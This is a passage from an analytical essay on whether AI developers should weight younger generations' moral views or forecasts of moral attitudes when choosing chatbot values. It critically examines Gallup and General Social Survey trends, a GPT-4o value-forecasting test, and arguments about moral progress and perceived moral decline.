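Small changes can add up over a lifetime if they all go in the same direction. At 0.07 standard deviations per decade, they would total 0.35 over 50 years of adult life. That is about as large as the age gap on homosexuality in the Pew surveys, where Cohen's h, a roughly comparable measure, was 0.33. So change at this pace as people age could in principle produce or close such a gap. But people's individual trends often point in different directions and partly cancel out, and most of Lersch's 428 measures are not about morality. Sociologists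 are still debating how much individual change contributes, which *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, a conference paper from August 2026, describes as a central question in the field.

### Same-sex marriage

Attitudes to same-sex marriage are the clearest case of rapid change within cohorts. In Gallup's polls, support for legal recognition rose from 27% of American adults in 1996 to 71% in 2022.

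In 2026, the youngest and oldest groups were 26 points apart in support and about 42 years apart in average age, or about 0.6 points per birth year. If the whole gap is a cohort effect and was equally wide throughout, cohort replacement would have raised support by about 16 points. The other 28 points of the increase would have come from people changing their minds. The gap may have been wider in some years, but even if it had been twice as wide the whole time, replacement would leave about 12 points unexplained.

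Everyone aged 55 or over in 2026 was at least 25 in 1996, when about a quarter of all adults supported same-sex marriage. Support in this group is now 52%. Unless the survivors were very unlike other adults in 1996, support among the same cohorts has roughly doubled. Cohort replacement cannot explain that, because only immigrants can join a cohort after it is born.

The panel evidence is consistent with this, since support for same-sex marriage had one of the higher values of φ among the moral questions that Kiley and Vaisey tested. This means that many of the people who changed their answer between the first two interviews kept the new one. Kiley and Vaisey attribute this to the unusual prominence of the issue and to politicians changing sides, with Obama and other leading Democrats coming out in favour and some Republicans following. They had predicted that people of all ages, not only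 the young, would update on this issue. Because φ misses any shift that everyone shares, it probably understates how far opinion moved.

Public support for legalising marijuana also rose a great deal in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak signs of people updating their views, and concluded that cohort replacement accounted for most of the change. A developer who saw only that young people were more favourable on both issues, and that the national average was rising, could not have told that older people were largely keeping their views on marijuana while changing their minds about the other issue.

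Kiley and Vaisey think that attitudes on only a few issues at a time can shift as they did on same-sex marriage, because the public can't pay close attention to more. If they are right, cohort replacement is a reasonable default explanation for changes in most moral attitudes, but attitudes about AI may be an exception. AI is in the news every day, the technology is changing quickly, and few people had a settled view of how a chatbot should behave before using one. No panel study has yet followed these attitudes long enough to check.

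The case also weakens the idea that old people's views are fixed and will matter less and less. If a government had written the majority opinion of adults over 25 into a permanent rule in 1996, about half of those still alive would now disagree with it. Asking the same people again would have revealed much of the change, without giving young people's views extra weight. People can also change their minds again, and acceptance of same-sex relationships in the United States has slipped since 2022.

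## Recent reversals and attempts to forecast moral attitudes

Using young people as stand-ins for the future and training AI on a forecast of moral attitudes both work only if those attitudes change in a roughly predictable way. The rise in American acceptance of same-sex relations looked about as predictable as such changes get, but acceptance fell in the early 2020s.

### Gallup's polls since 2022

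Every May, Gallup asks Americans whether various behaviours are morally acceptable. The share who accepted gay or lesbian relations rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022. It dropped to 64% in 2023, stayed there through 2025 and was 62% in 2026. Support for legal same-sex marriage began to fall after 2023, from 71% that year to 65% in 2026. Acceptance of changing one's gender has fallen from 46% to 38% since Gallup first asked about it in 2021.

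In 2026, acceptance also fell for behaviours where it had mostly been steady, such as birth control. This table shows the percentage of respondents who called each behaviour morally acceptable.

| Behaviour | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Birth control | 90 | 83 |
| Divorce | 75 | 74 |
| Sex between unmarried people | 68 | 65 |
| Having a baby outside marriage | 67 | 58 |
| Gay or lesbian relations | 64 | 62 |
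| Gambling | 63 | 57 |
| Research on stem cells from human embryos | 63 | 59 |
| The death penalty | 56 | 52 |
| Abortion | 49 | 49 |
| Sex between teenagers | 41 | 35 |

Gallup's review of its polls up to 2025 had already found that the long trend towards permissive answers had mostly stopped. Gallup counts five of the falls in acceptance in 2026 as significant: birth control, births outside marriage, gambling, teenage sex and cloning animals. It tracks 20 behaviours, so chance alone should produce about one apparently significant change a year. Five in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, but all the answers come from the same thousand or so people, and one unusually strict sample would lower acceptance on many questions at once. The 2027 poll will therefore be very important for judging whether these newer falls are real.

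The falls aren't simply a turn to conservatism, since acceptance also reached record lows for the death penalty and medical testing on animals, both of which Republicans accept more readily than Democrats do. Different groups also seem to have changed their views on different subjects. Since 2022, acceptance of gay or lesbian relations has dropped from 56% to 35% among Republicans and hardly changed among Democrats. Acceptance of gambling and births outside marriage fell by 13 points in a single year among independents.

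### The General Social Survey

The General Social Survey asks whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes, or not wrong at all. Max Ghenis of PolicyEngine, an organisation that simulates the effects of policies on households, calculated the share of liberal answers to this and other questions. The next table gives some of the percentages from Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*

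| Answer | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex relations are not wrong at all | 57 | 62 | 61 | 55 |
| Premarital sex is not wrong at all | 62 | 66 | 69 | 65 |
| A woman should be able to get a legal abortion for any reason | 50 | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| Opposes the death penalty | 37 | 44 | 40 | 40 |

The earlier figures in the first row match the survey's own counts. In the General Social Survey's *homosex* table, 1,621 of the 2,611 people who chose one of the four answers in 2021 said "not wrong at all", or 62%. In 2022, 1,377 of 2,249 did, or 61%. The table ends in 2022, so the 2024 figure (54.7% before rounding) relies on Ghenis's calculation from the survey's data file.

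The counts also show some mistakes. Ghenis's book chapter *Simulating Values* gives 72% for 2022, which makes the fall look like 17 points instead of six or seven. The preprint describes 55% as well above any level before 2018, but according to the counts, acceptance was already 52% in 2016, close to its 2024 level.

A change in survey method could look like a change in opinion. NORC, which runs the survey, asks anyone using its figures from 2021 onward to warn readers of this (*What's New in 2024*). Interviewers used to visit people at home. In 2021, during the pandemic, people filled in a questionnaire online, and since 2022 they have answered in person, online or by telephone. Some people may admit disapproval online that they would hide from an interviewer, so comparing 2018 with 2021 is risky.

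But most of the fall on same-sex relations came between 2022 and 2024, and NORC used the same design in both years. NORC also found that offering people the website or the interview first made no difference to the estimates. Chance isn't a good explanation either, because with about 2,000 answers a year, the margin of error on a change between two years is about three points, or somewhat more after allowing for how NORC draws its sample. I think acceptance really fell, though probably not by exactly the amount Ghenis gives.

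### Young and old changed together

Ghenis also breaks down the answer "not wrong at all" by age.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 79% | 68% | 61% | 53% |
| 2024 | 69% | 61% | 51% | 45% |

Acceptance fell by 7 to 10 points in every group, while the gap between the youngest and the oldest only narrowed from 26 points to 24. This looks like a period effect. Cohort replacement was raising acceptance over the same period, by about half a point a year if the age gap is a cohort effect, so acceptance among people who were already adults must have fallen by more than the national figure did.

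In 2021, acceptance among people under 30 was 17 points above the national figure. A developer who used young people's views as a forecast would have expected the country to become more accepting, but it became less so. Young people's own views also changed, so a chatbot trained to match them in 2021 would have been ten points off by 2024, even for people of the same age.

Ghenis writes in the preprint that the fall was concentrated among Republicans and young adults, but people aged 45 to 64 moved as much as those under 30. The party figures also don't seem to match the total. Acceptance fell by five points among Democrats, two among independents and seven among Republicans, which would average about five, but the total fell by seven. This may be because fewer people called themselves Democrats in 2024, or because Ghenis calculated the figures in different ways.

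The size of the age gap also depends on the survey. In Gallup (2024), 72% of people aged 18 to 34 and 57% of those aged 55 and over accepted same-sex relations, a gap of 15 points. The gap in the General Social Survey that year was 24 points. The two surveys use different question wording and age groups, and each of Gallup's age groups contains only a few hundred people.

In *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026) found that younger people's attitudes changed most. They analysed 2.5 million tests that Americans took between 2021 and 2024 on the Project Implicit website, which measures bias. One question asked whether people preferred straight or gay people, on a scale from −3 (a strong preference for gay people) to +3 (a strong preference for straight people). Younger respondents' average rose from −0.17, a slight preference for gay people, to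 −0.01, which is close to neutral. Older respondents' average rose only from 0.24 to 0.27.

Charlesworth and colleagues also report some alarming percentages, such as a 242% rise in young people's implicit anti-gay bias, which researchers infer from how fast people sort words and pictures. The score rose from 0.02 to 0.07, and almost any change from a score so near zero is large as a percentage. The participants were volunteers, although the researchers adjusted for changes in who took part. The test also measures preference for one group over another, which is different from judging a group's conduct wrong.

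### The case for expecting a rebound

In *Backlash of Homophobia?* (2023), the statistics writer Allen Downey argued that the drop in acceptance of same-sex relations from 71% to 64% in Gallup's 2023 poll was unlikely to be a lasting reversal. Gallup's figures often moved by four points from one year to the next. The 2022 figure was a record high, so some decline was likely anyway, and the 2023 figure was still close to the long-term trend. Downey also pointed out that cohort replacement was raising acceptance and could not go backwards. He thought people who had changed their minds were unlikely to change them back, because the range of people we care about has tended to expand through history.

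Of the seven-point drop, Downey attributed one point to a return to the trend, four or five to ordinary variation, and the remaining one or two to a real change in opinion, which he expected to be brief. He said he would bet on a rise of at least three points the next year and wouldn't be surprised by a rise of seven to ten.

The figure stayed at 64% in the next two polls and was 62% in 2026. If most of the earlier drop had been chance, the figure should have recovered, but it did not in any of these three polls.

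In 2023 it was still sensible not to infer a reversal from one poll. In Gallup's (2025) series, support for same-sex marriage rose from 63% in 2019 to 70% in 2021, so quick moves of this size do happen, and some may not last. Downey was also right that cohort replacement raises acceptance. But it adds only about half a percentage point a year, and a change of mind among people of all ages can easily outweigh that for a decade. The argument's last point, which relied on the historical pattern, was the weakest because the new figures cast doubt on that pattern.

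Downey's later analysis, *Sexual morality*, uses General Social Survey data up to 2024. It finds that opposition to same-sex relations fell by almost 50 points in the 30 years after 1990 and has risen "a little" since 2020, mostly as a period effect. The model has no separate term for ageing, so any effect of age would appear as one of the other effects. The rise looks smaller than in Ghenis's figures partly because Downey smooths the data. He also counts people as opposed only if they say such relations are always or almost always wrong, so a move from "not wrong at all" to "wrong only sometimes" would not change his measure.

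### Alignment as a forecasting problem

Ghenis used the survey to test a proposal to treat AI alignment partly as a problem of forecasting where values are heading. Preference training copies what raters prefer now, and written principles reflect what their writers think now, but moral attitudes change. One attraction of the proposal is that anyone can check a forecast for 2024 against the 2024 survey, unlike a claim about what fully informed people would want.

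*Simulating Values* describes how this could lead to an alignment target. Researchers would first give a language model old survey results and test whether it predicted later ones better than simple methods did. If so, they would use it to project people's values much further, to a time when people had reflected more and no longer had to worry about scarcity. The result would be a distribution of values, not a single set. In the chapter's illustration, 30% of people prioritise individual liberty, 25% collective welfare and 20% the environment, with the rest divided among other outlooks. An AI system would then favour actions acceptable to most of these groups and avoid any that were disastrous by a large minority's standards.

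ProgressGym tested forecasts of this kind on texts from nine centuries. Surveys cover a much shorter period but allow more frequent checks. Other researchers are pursuing the same idea. For example, *Beyond Static Snapshots* (Pi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the World Values Survey.

### What GPT-4o predicted

Ghenis's cleanest test used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could not have seen the 2024 answers because its training data ended in October 2023 and NORC began collecting them in April 2024. Ghenis told the model it was a social scientist in 2021 and gave it the share of Americans who had said "not wrong at all" in six earlier surveys, from 11% in 1973 to 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021. GPT-4o forecast 69% for 2024, with a 90% interval from 66% to 72%, but the actual figure was 54.7%.

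GPT-4o's forecast did little more than continue the trend, since a straight line through the last two figures gives 67%. Assuming no change since 2021 would have halved the error, to about seven points. The model also forecast that 73% would support legalising marijuana, with an interval from 70% to 76%, but the actual figure was 68.5%. Both results fell outside the model's 90% intervals.

Ghenis gave GPT-4o no figures after 2021. NORC published the 2022 results in May 2023, with acceptance at 61%. Including that figure would have made the first forecast easier, because it was a reason to suspect that the rise had stopped.

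In a second test, covering 16 questions, Ghenis gave an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the 2010 figures and asked it to predict the 2024 ones. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change. Most of the questions were about public spending, trust or politics. The four closest to moral attitudes are below, with shares in per cent and errors in percentage points.

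| Answer | 2010 | 2024 | Forecast | Error of forecast | Error if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana should be legal | 48 | 68 | 60 | 8 | 20 |
| Premarital sex is not wrong at all | 53 | 65 | 56 | 9 | 12 |
| Abortion should be legal for any reason | 44 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 16 |
| Opposes the death penalty | 32 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 8 |

The model's average error on these four is about ten points, which is worse than on the rest. It did better than assuming no change mostly because of its marijuana forecast. It predicted a two-point rise on abortion, where the actual rise was 16 points, and it got the direction of change wrong on the death penalty.

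### How much the test can bear

The results come from a single-author preprint that does not appear to have been peer reviewed yet. Ghenis calls the work exploratory and acknowledges choosing questions on which opinion had changed, which may make the model look better than it is.

A more serious problem is that the 14-year forecast may have covered only six years. GPT-3.5's training data ran to September 2021, so it may well have included the survey's results up to 2018, a possibility Ghenis mentions. The table of 16 results also leaves out same-sex relations, although the preprint's list of questions includes it. The question with the largest error in the first test therefore doesn't count towards the average error in the second.

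Some of the figures conflict. The introduction says language models did 2.2 times better than standard statistical methods, but in the 16-question test they did 1.44 times better than a simpler method. The larger number may come from a comparison with the average of past years. *Simulating Values* reports an average error of 4.8 points for GPT-4o, 7.2 for a straight line and 10.6 for the average of past years, and 10.6 ÷ 4.8 is about 2.2. The average of past years is a very poor forecast of anything that has been rising for decades. Compared with the straight line, GPT-4o did 1.5 times better. The preprint also reports the right direction of change on 15 of the 16 questions, but its table marks two as wrong. One of those two hardly matters, because the share of Americans who called themselves liberal was 29% in both years.

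The models' ranges were also too narrow, containing 59% of the results when they should have contained 80%. Ghenis widened them by 21% to fit the 2024 results and then produced forecasts as far ahead as 2100, but this left no results to test the wider ranges against. The preprint's forecast for acceptance of same-sex relations in 2030 is 66%, with a range from 57% to 75%. *Simulating Values* gives 62%, with a range from 49% to 75%. For marijuana in 2050, the upper end of the range is 103%, which is impossible.

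Ghenis responds to the missed forecast on same-sex relations by arguing that short-term changes are mostly irrelevant to alignment, because what matters is what people would value after long reflection and without material hardship. As evidence that greater wealth might make everyone more accepting, Ghenis notes that 67% of the richest quarter of Americans accepted same-sex relations in 2024, compared with 43% of the poorest quarter. But richer people also tend to be more educated, and Ghenis concedes that the difference does not show that income causes acceptance.

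This response also gives up the proposal's main advantage, testability. A forecast for 2024 was worth making because the survey results could refute it, but we can't survey people who have reflected for a century in a world without scarcity unless such a world comes about. If forecasters can dismiss every failed forecast as a short-term fluctuation, the proposal again relies on idealised values, which Ghenis had hoped to replace with something testable.

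### Other forecasters

Human experts haven't done much better. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments that the psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues organised for social scientists. Teams forecast 12 monthly measures of American society, including racial bias, political polarisation and life satisfaction. In the first tournament, 86 teams saw 39 months of past data and forecast the next 12 months. The study compared their forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and those from three simple methods: the average of past values, a random walk and a straight-line trend.

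On average, the experts were no more accurate than the public, although they did better on four of the 12 measures. They beat all three simple methods on only one measure. In the second tournament, six months later, 120 teams beat all three methods on five measures, four of which concerned racial bias. Teams did better if they had studied the subject, combined several disciplines, based their forecasts on past data and used simpler models. But only one of the first tournament's top teams was among the winners of the second, so the top teams may have been partly lucky.

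The first forecasts began in May 2020, and the pandemic made forecasting harder by upsetting many trends. None of the measures was a moral judgement like those Gallup asks about, and a year is a short time for attitudes to change. Long trends might be easier to forecast than monthly changes. Even so, the results give developers little reason to rely on a panel of experts to forecast moral attitudes.

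A forecasting method that has worked before can also fail. Charlesworth and colleagues had earlier used data from 2007 to 2015 to forecast bias from 2016 to 2020, and the forecasts were accurate. The same kind of statistical model, fitted to data from 2007 to 2020, then predicted that bias against gay people would keep falling, but it rose slightly. For six of the 12 measures of bias, the model's errors were larger than those from simply assuming that the next value would equal the last.

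The ranges around these forecasts were more accurate. For eight of the 12 measures, at least 80% of the months from 2021 to 2024 fell within the 80% range, although the paper's text describes most of the trends as falling outside it. Forecasts are still awkward to use as targets for AI values. GPT-4o's range was narrow enough to give a developer a clear target, but it was wrong. The more believable range for 2030, 49% to 75%, is too wide to settle whether most Americans will accept same-sex relations.

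All of these methods extrapolate from past numbers without explaining them. In *The Connection Between Moral Positions and Moral Arguments Drives Opinion Change* (2019), Pontus Strimling and colleagues proposed an explanation based on which arguments persuade people. Arguments about harm and fairness, they reasoned, can persuade almost anyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority or purity appeal mainly to conservatives. A position with better harm and fairness arguments than its opposite should therefore gain support among both liberals and conservatives, and a larger advantage should make it gain support faster. They reported that this fitted 44 years of American polls on 74 moral issues, and it would explain why attitudes to gay rights changed so quickly.

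Downey makes a similar suggestion in *Sexual morality*. Opposition to extramarital affairs has barely changed in 50 years, perhaps because affairs do obvious harm, whereas opposition to premarital sex, which owes more to religion and custom, has fallen a great deal.

Unlike a trend line, Strimling's model could in principle forecast opinion on a question that nobody has yet polled, such as whether a chatbot may pretend to be a dead relative. Researchers would only need to find out which arguments people consider relevant. The model also fits the decline in acceptance of the death penalty and animal testing quite well. But it does not fit the 21-point fall in Republicans' acceptance of same-sex relations, because it predicts that conservatives will move in the same direction as liberals, only later. The arguments about harm and fairness were much the same in 2026 as in 2022, but according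 to Gallup, conservative leaders had begun to push back against programmes meant to foster acceptance. A few years of data can't refute a theory about change over decades, but they do suggest that politics can override good arguments for some time.

Forecasts can also miss the start of a change. In the General Social Survey, the share of respondents who saw nothing wrong in same-sex relations was 11% in 1973 and 13% in 1990. Someone extending that trend in 1990 would have predicted less than 20% for 2021, but the actual figure was 62%.

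### A correct forecast may still be a bad target

If a developer in 2021 had known for certain that acceptance of same-sex relations would fall from 62% to 55% by 2024, using forecasts to set its chatbot's values would have meant making the chatbot slightly less accepting in advance. Many people who like the idea of forecasting would refuse to do this, because they expected forecasts to favour the views they already hold. But anyone who follows forecasts only when they like the result is relying on their own moral judgement, and the forecast adds nothing to it.

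The objection also applies to changes that most readers of this report will approve of. Someone who disapproved of same-sex relations in 1973 could have believed a forecast of 62% acceptance and concluded that the country would get worse. A forecast estimates how many people will hold a view, not whether they will have good reasons for it. They might hold it because they had learned something, because a political party had campaigned for it, or because chatbots had repeated it to them for years. In the last case, a developer that trained its chatbot on the forecast would have helped make it come true.

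Ghenis accepts much of this. The preprint distinguishes predicting values from prescribing them, and would forbid developers from using a forecast to override what people want now without a democratic mandate. Ghenis also admits that choosing which future to forecast is a political decision, because people who had grown rich and deliberated together might end up with different values from people who remained unequal and divided.

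Even with those limits, forecasts can help with planning. A developer that regularly reviews its principles could start with those on which opinion seems likely to change. But to build the forecast values into its AI now, it would need a separate reason to think the later view will be better.

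## Whether later generations' moral views are better

A history of moral progress might give AI developers a reason to favour young people's moral views. Hardly anyone now defends slavery or thinks a husband should control his wife's property, though both once had wide support. If moral views have improved over the centuries, and much of the improvement came from new generations who were less attached to the views they inherited, then young people's views would be better evidence of what is right than their grandparents'. Developers could then favour the young for being more often correct, regardless of how long they have left to live.

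The argument also assumes that whatever made earlier generations improve on their parents is still at work, and it requires us to accept young people's moral views on every issue. Young Americans in Pew's surveys objected to extreme wealth more often than older ones did, and many supporters of the argument would gladly count this as evidence against extreme wealth. But the young also objected more often to contraceptives. Anyone who counts young people's views as evidence on wealth but not on contraceptives is using some other standard to decide when the young are right.

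### Progress or drift

The argument often comes up in debates about extending life. In *Effects of anti-aging research on the long-term future*, Barnett (2020) considers, among many other topics, how a cure for ageing might affect social attitudes and value drift. If people with outdated moral views never died, moral change might slow, which some people see as a drawback of curing ageing.

Those who think later generations' moral views are better argue that young people can examine their elders' views, and the alternatives, without having spent decades defending any of them. Even if ageing were cured, people would still have confirmation bias, the habit of noticing whatever supports their existing beliefs. Other things being equal, positions with better reasons behind them should gain support, so supporters of this view expect later generations to be less prejudiced and to care more about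 animals. They concede that older people may still have better views at any given moment, because older people know more.

That concession makes the argument harder to apply to AI, because a developer has to choose between people who are 20 and people who are 70 today. Even if today's 20-year-olds will have better views at 70 than today's 70-year-olds do, it doesn't follow that they have better views already.

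Critics say that values have merely drifted. Almost any generation from an earlier century would have hated much of what we value, so we should expect to hate some of what our descendants value. People who grow up with robot servants, for example, might see no point in giving robots legal rights. Values can change in many independent ways, and critics think far more of these changes would be worse by our standards than better. Supporters reply that each bad change is much less likely than each good one, as long as reason and reflection have some influence.

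Polling research by Strimling and colleagues found that positions with better arguments about harm and fairness gained support. This suggests that arguments have some influence on moral views, though how much is hard to measure. However, some people who favor generational turnover do so partly because they expect to agree with the new generation. That expectation explains their preference, but it isn't evidence that the new generation is right.

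### What would make a later view better

A moral realist, who holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, has to show that the causes of moral change tend to lead people towards the truth. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have good reason to hold it.

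Evolutionary debunking arguments are based on the claim that natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with whether those values are correct. If this discredits all moral views, it discredits those of every generation. Dale and Saad also discuss narrower versions, including one against our preference for our own species. But even a successful narrow argument would rarely favour an age group. Hardly anyone of any age in the Pew surveys thought eating meat was wrong, so an argument that vindicated those few would count against the great majority of both young and old.

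We can ask the same question about the causes of a generation's views. If young adults object to spanking because they have read about its effects on children, the cause of their view has something to do with whether spanking is wrong. That may not be true if they object because their friends do, or if a 70-year-old approves of spanking because her parents did it.

Anti-realists, who deny that there are moral truths independent of what people think or feel, have to say what makes a change progress. They usually answer that a view is better if it is closer to our idealised values. Critics of the argument from progress ask why replacing everyone alive with people born later would reliably lead to those values, since new people may have more information but also new biases. Dale and Saad add that people who think morality depends on our attitudes are under pressure to explain how progress is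 possible, and therefore how anyone can be mistaken about morality.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's account makes some headway without settling this dispute. As summarised in Sauer's *Butchering Benevolence* (2019), it focuses on the widening of moral concern to people who have no strategic value as partners in cooperation, which standard evolutionary explanations seem unable to account for. Buchanan and Powell infer that it is unjustified to assume our inherited psychology severely limits such progress, and they argue that the gains can last under favourable social and economic conditions. Realists can see the widening as a discovery and anti-realists can see it as people applying their own principles more consistently, but both can investigate when it happens.

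On this account, a generation that grew up with conflict or scarcity could easily be less inclusive than its parents, so a younger generation's views aren't necessarily better. The account also doesn't resolve some of the questions that divide age groups. Both sides of the abortion debate say that the other leaves somebody out, and a dispute about gambling isn't about whose interests count. Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, argues for a pluralist account of progress, which could cover more kinds of change. But someone would then have to decide what to do when a society improved in one way and got worse in another. PhilArchive's *Moral progress* lists among the subject's open questions which criteria to use and how moral disagreement should affect that choice. A developer who hoped to avoid moral disagreement by following progress would still face it when choosing the criteria.

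### Two youth movements

On 1 February 1960, four Black first-year students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and asked for service. Within two months students were holding similar sit-ins across the South, and the Greensboro shop began serving Black customers at the counter that July. The students refused to accept a practice that many of their elders endured or defended, and few people today would say they were wrong.

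However, older people had done much of the groundwork. Middle-aged lawyers had won the case against segregated schools in 1954, and Ella Baker, who brought the student leaders together in April 1960, was 56. Young people also opposed the movement. When students held a sit-in at a lunch counter in Jackson, Mississippi, in 1963, many of those who poured ketchup and sugar over them came from a nearby white high school. We admire the beliefs of a movement of young people, but an alignment target weighted towards the young would reflect the beliefs of the average young person, which in Mississippi were different.

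In 1966, Mao Zedong encouraged Chinese students to form Red Guard groups and attack the "Four Olds": old ideas, old culture, old customs and old habits. They wrecked temples, ransacked homes and beat teachers, some of them to death. By an official count, the violence killed more than 1,700 people in Beijing that August and September. Few generations have been less attached to inherited views, so being less attached to them can't be enough to make people's morals better.

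Defenders of the argument can reply that the Red Guards weren't thinking for themselves, because they were following a 72-year-old leader in a country where it was dangerous to disagree with him. This is a good reply, but it bases the argument on independent thinking instead of age. If the students in Greensboro had better judgement because they had heard both sides and reached their own conclusions, a developer should look for people of any age who have done that.

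### Judging the past by the values that won

Because we judge the past by our own standards, even random change can look like progress. Suppose that there are 100 moral questions with two possible answers each, and that every generation switches its answer to 20 of them, chosen at random. On average, other generations would share this many of our answers:

| Generation | 3 ago | 2 ago | 1 ago | Ours | 1 ahead | 2 ahead | 3 ahead |
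|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers shared with ours | 61 | 68 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 68 | 61 |

If moral views drifted over time without improving, and we judged them by our own, past generations would still seem to get closer to the right answers as they approached ours. Future generations would seem to move further away from them. Every other generation would see the same pattern centred on itself. Real moral learning would also make the past look worse the further back we looked, so we can't tell from this pattern whether we have learned anything.

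We also remember successful movements as progress and tend to forget how confident people in the failed ones were. In the early twentieth century, many communists and prohibitionists expected the whole world to adopt their view.

Some evidence of moral progress depends less on who won. Defenders of slavery were factually wrong about the abilities of the people they enslaved. Some harms are also bad by almost anyone's standards. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) cites historical research suggesting that conquest, slavery, murder and rape have declined greatly over the last few centuries. I think this is good evidence that people treat each other better than they used to, and some evidence that their moral views have improved.

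But the evidence for moral progress covers centuries, and the progress was far from steady. *Trust the Process* (Sauer, 2025) quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote in 2007 that the wars of the twentieth century had ended the expectation of steady moral improvement. Today's young and old adults were born about 50 years apart. A trend over three hundred years can include long periods of decline, so it is weak evidence about which of two living generations has the better views.

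### Why adults think the young are getting worse

Looking back, people may see a long moral improvement and overrate the young as its latest step, but older people are also biased against the young. Protzko and Schooler (2019), in *Kids these days*, investigated why adults so often believe that children are in decline. They ran five studies of American adults and registered their plans in advance. In the first three, a total of 3,458 people compared today's children with children when they themselves were young.

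| Study | Participants | Average belief about today's children | Who saw more decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,824 | Less respectful of their elders | People with more authoritarian attitudes |
| 2 | 134 | No change in intelligence | People who did better on a vocabulary test |
| 3 | 1,500 | Enjoy reading less | People who recognised more authors' names |

So people saw children as especially lacking in the traits they themselves were strong in. In the second study, more intelligent participants were more likely to think that children were becoming less intelligent, even though American children's test scores had been rising.

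Protzko and Schooler suggest that adults remember few details of other people's childhoods and fill the gaps with what they themselves are like now. In the fourth study, people who said they enjoyed reading now also remembered their childhood friends enjoying it more. In the fifth, the researchers gave 1,500 people the test of authors' names and told them, at random, that they were in the top or bottom 15% of the population. Those told they had done badly remembered enjoying reading less as children, and this false memory made them slightly less convinced that children had changed for the worse.

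The effect was tiny, about 0.009 on a standardised scale, and there was no detectable effect by any other route. Protzko and Schooler acknowledge that other mechanisms must be involved and that they can't rule out real declines. But people have complained about disrespectful children for more than two thousand years, and respect is very unlikely to have been falling all that time.

Adults have long blamed new technology as well. Protzko and Schooler, in *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, give the example of Socrates, who feared that writing would make learners forgetful. Older people may be making the same mistake when they dismiss young people's views about chatbots because they think screens have ruined the young.

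### Whether morality is declining

Mastroianni and Gilbert studied beliefs about the morality of people in general. They first collected 177 poll questions about whether morality had changed, which were put to a total of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, a majority said morality had declined. The same was true of 86% of 58 questions asked in 59 other countries.

In one experiment, 387 Americans rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times.

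| Time | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before | 5.14 |
| Year of birth | 5.13 |
| When the participant was 20 | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

Participants of all ages therefore thought the decline had started after they were born. Transparent Replications, a project that repeats published psychology studies, found the same pattern. Old people reported more total decline than young people, but only because they were describing more years. Both groups reported the same annual rate, so this mistaken belief is not limited to the old.

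To check whether the decline was real, Mastroianni and Gilbert analysed answers to 107 questions about present behaviour, such as whether people had recently let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. Pollsters had put these questions to about 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in the answers. They conclude that the decline is an illusion, and suggest that the illusion arises because people hear more bad news than good about strangers but forget past bad news faster.

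In *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenges the evidence that moral decline is an illusion. Most of the survey questions about behaviour cover only about 2000 to 2015. In one of the few older ones, the share of Americans who trust other people fell from about 45% to about 30% over 50 years, yet the year explains only 0.8% of the variation. Alexander suspects, but isn't certain, that this statistic makes large changes look small.

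His point holds up arithmetically. If the share of people who trust others fell in a straight line from 45% to 30%, the variance due to the year would be 0.15² ÷ 12, or about 0.0019. The total variance of the yes-or-no answers would be about 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.234. The year would therefore explain only about 0.8% of the variation, even though the share of people who trust others had fallen by a third. Such small percentages can't show that nothing important changed.

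Alexander also objects that none of the questions he found was about sex, marriage, religion, patriotism or hard work. Someone born in 1940 may have learned that morality meant going to church and waiting until marriage to have sex, and by those standards morality really has declined. Each generation may be judging later years by the rules it grew up with. In the example of the 100 moral questions, people who kept the answers they learned as children would see agreement with those answers fall from 100 to 80 in a single generation.

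This explanation works better for polls about "moral values" than for Mastroianni and Gilbert's experiments, which asked about kindness and honesty. Most people value both, whatever they think about premarital sex. But Alexander is right that we can't learn from the study which generation has better views on disputed subjects. Mastroianni and Gilbert deliberately left out topics whose moral importance varied between people or had changed over time, and those are the topics on which a developer would most need to choose between the views of young and old people.

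In Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026), about four in five Americans in every age group said in May 2026 that the country's moral values were getting worse. Responses differed more by party than by age, with 67% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats saying this.

In every Gallup poll on the question since 2002, at least 64% of respondents have said that the country's moral values were getting worse. Yet the share who rated those values excellent or good was about the same in 2025 (19%) as in 2002 (18%). If values had declined throughout, we might expect that share to have fallen steadily, so either the decline was an illusion or people lowered their standards as it went on. In 2026 the share fell to 12%, while the share who said values were getting worse rose by 14 points in a year. Opinions that change so quickly probably reflect politics and the news as much as any change in how people behave.

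Even if every complaint about the young were an illusion, that would only remove a reason to distrust their moral views. It wouldn't show that those views are better. Someone can be as kind and honest as her grandmother was and still be wrong about assisted dying.

### What experience teaches

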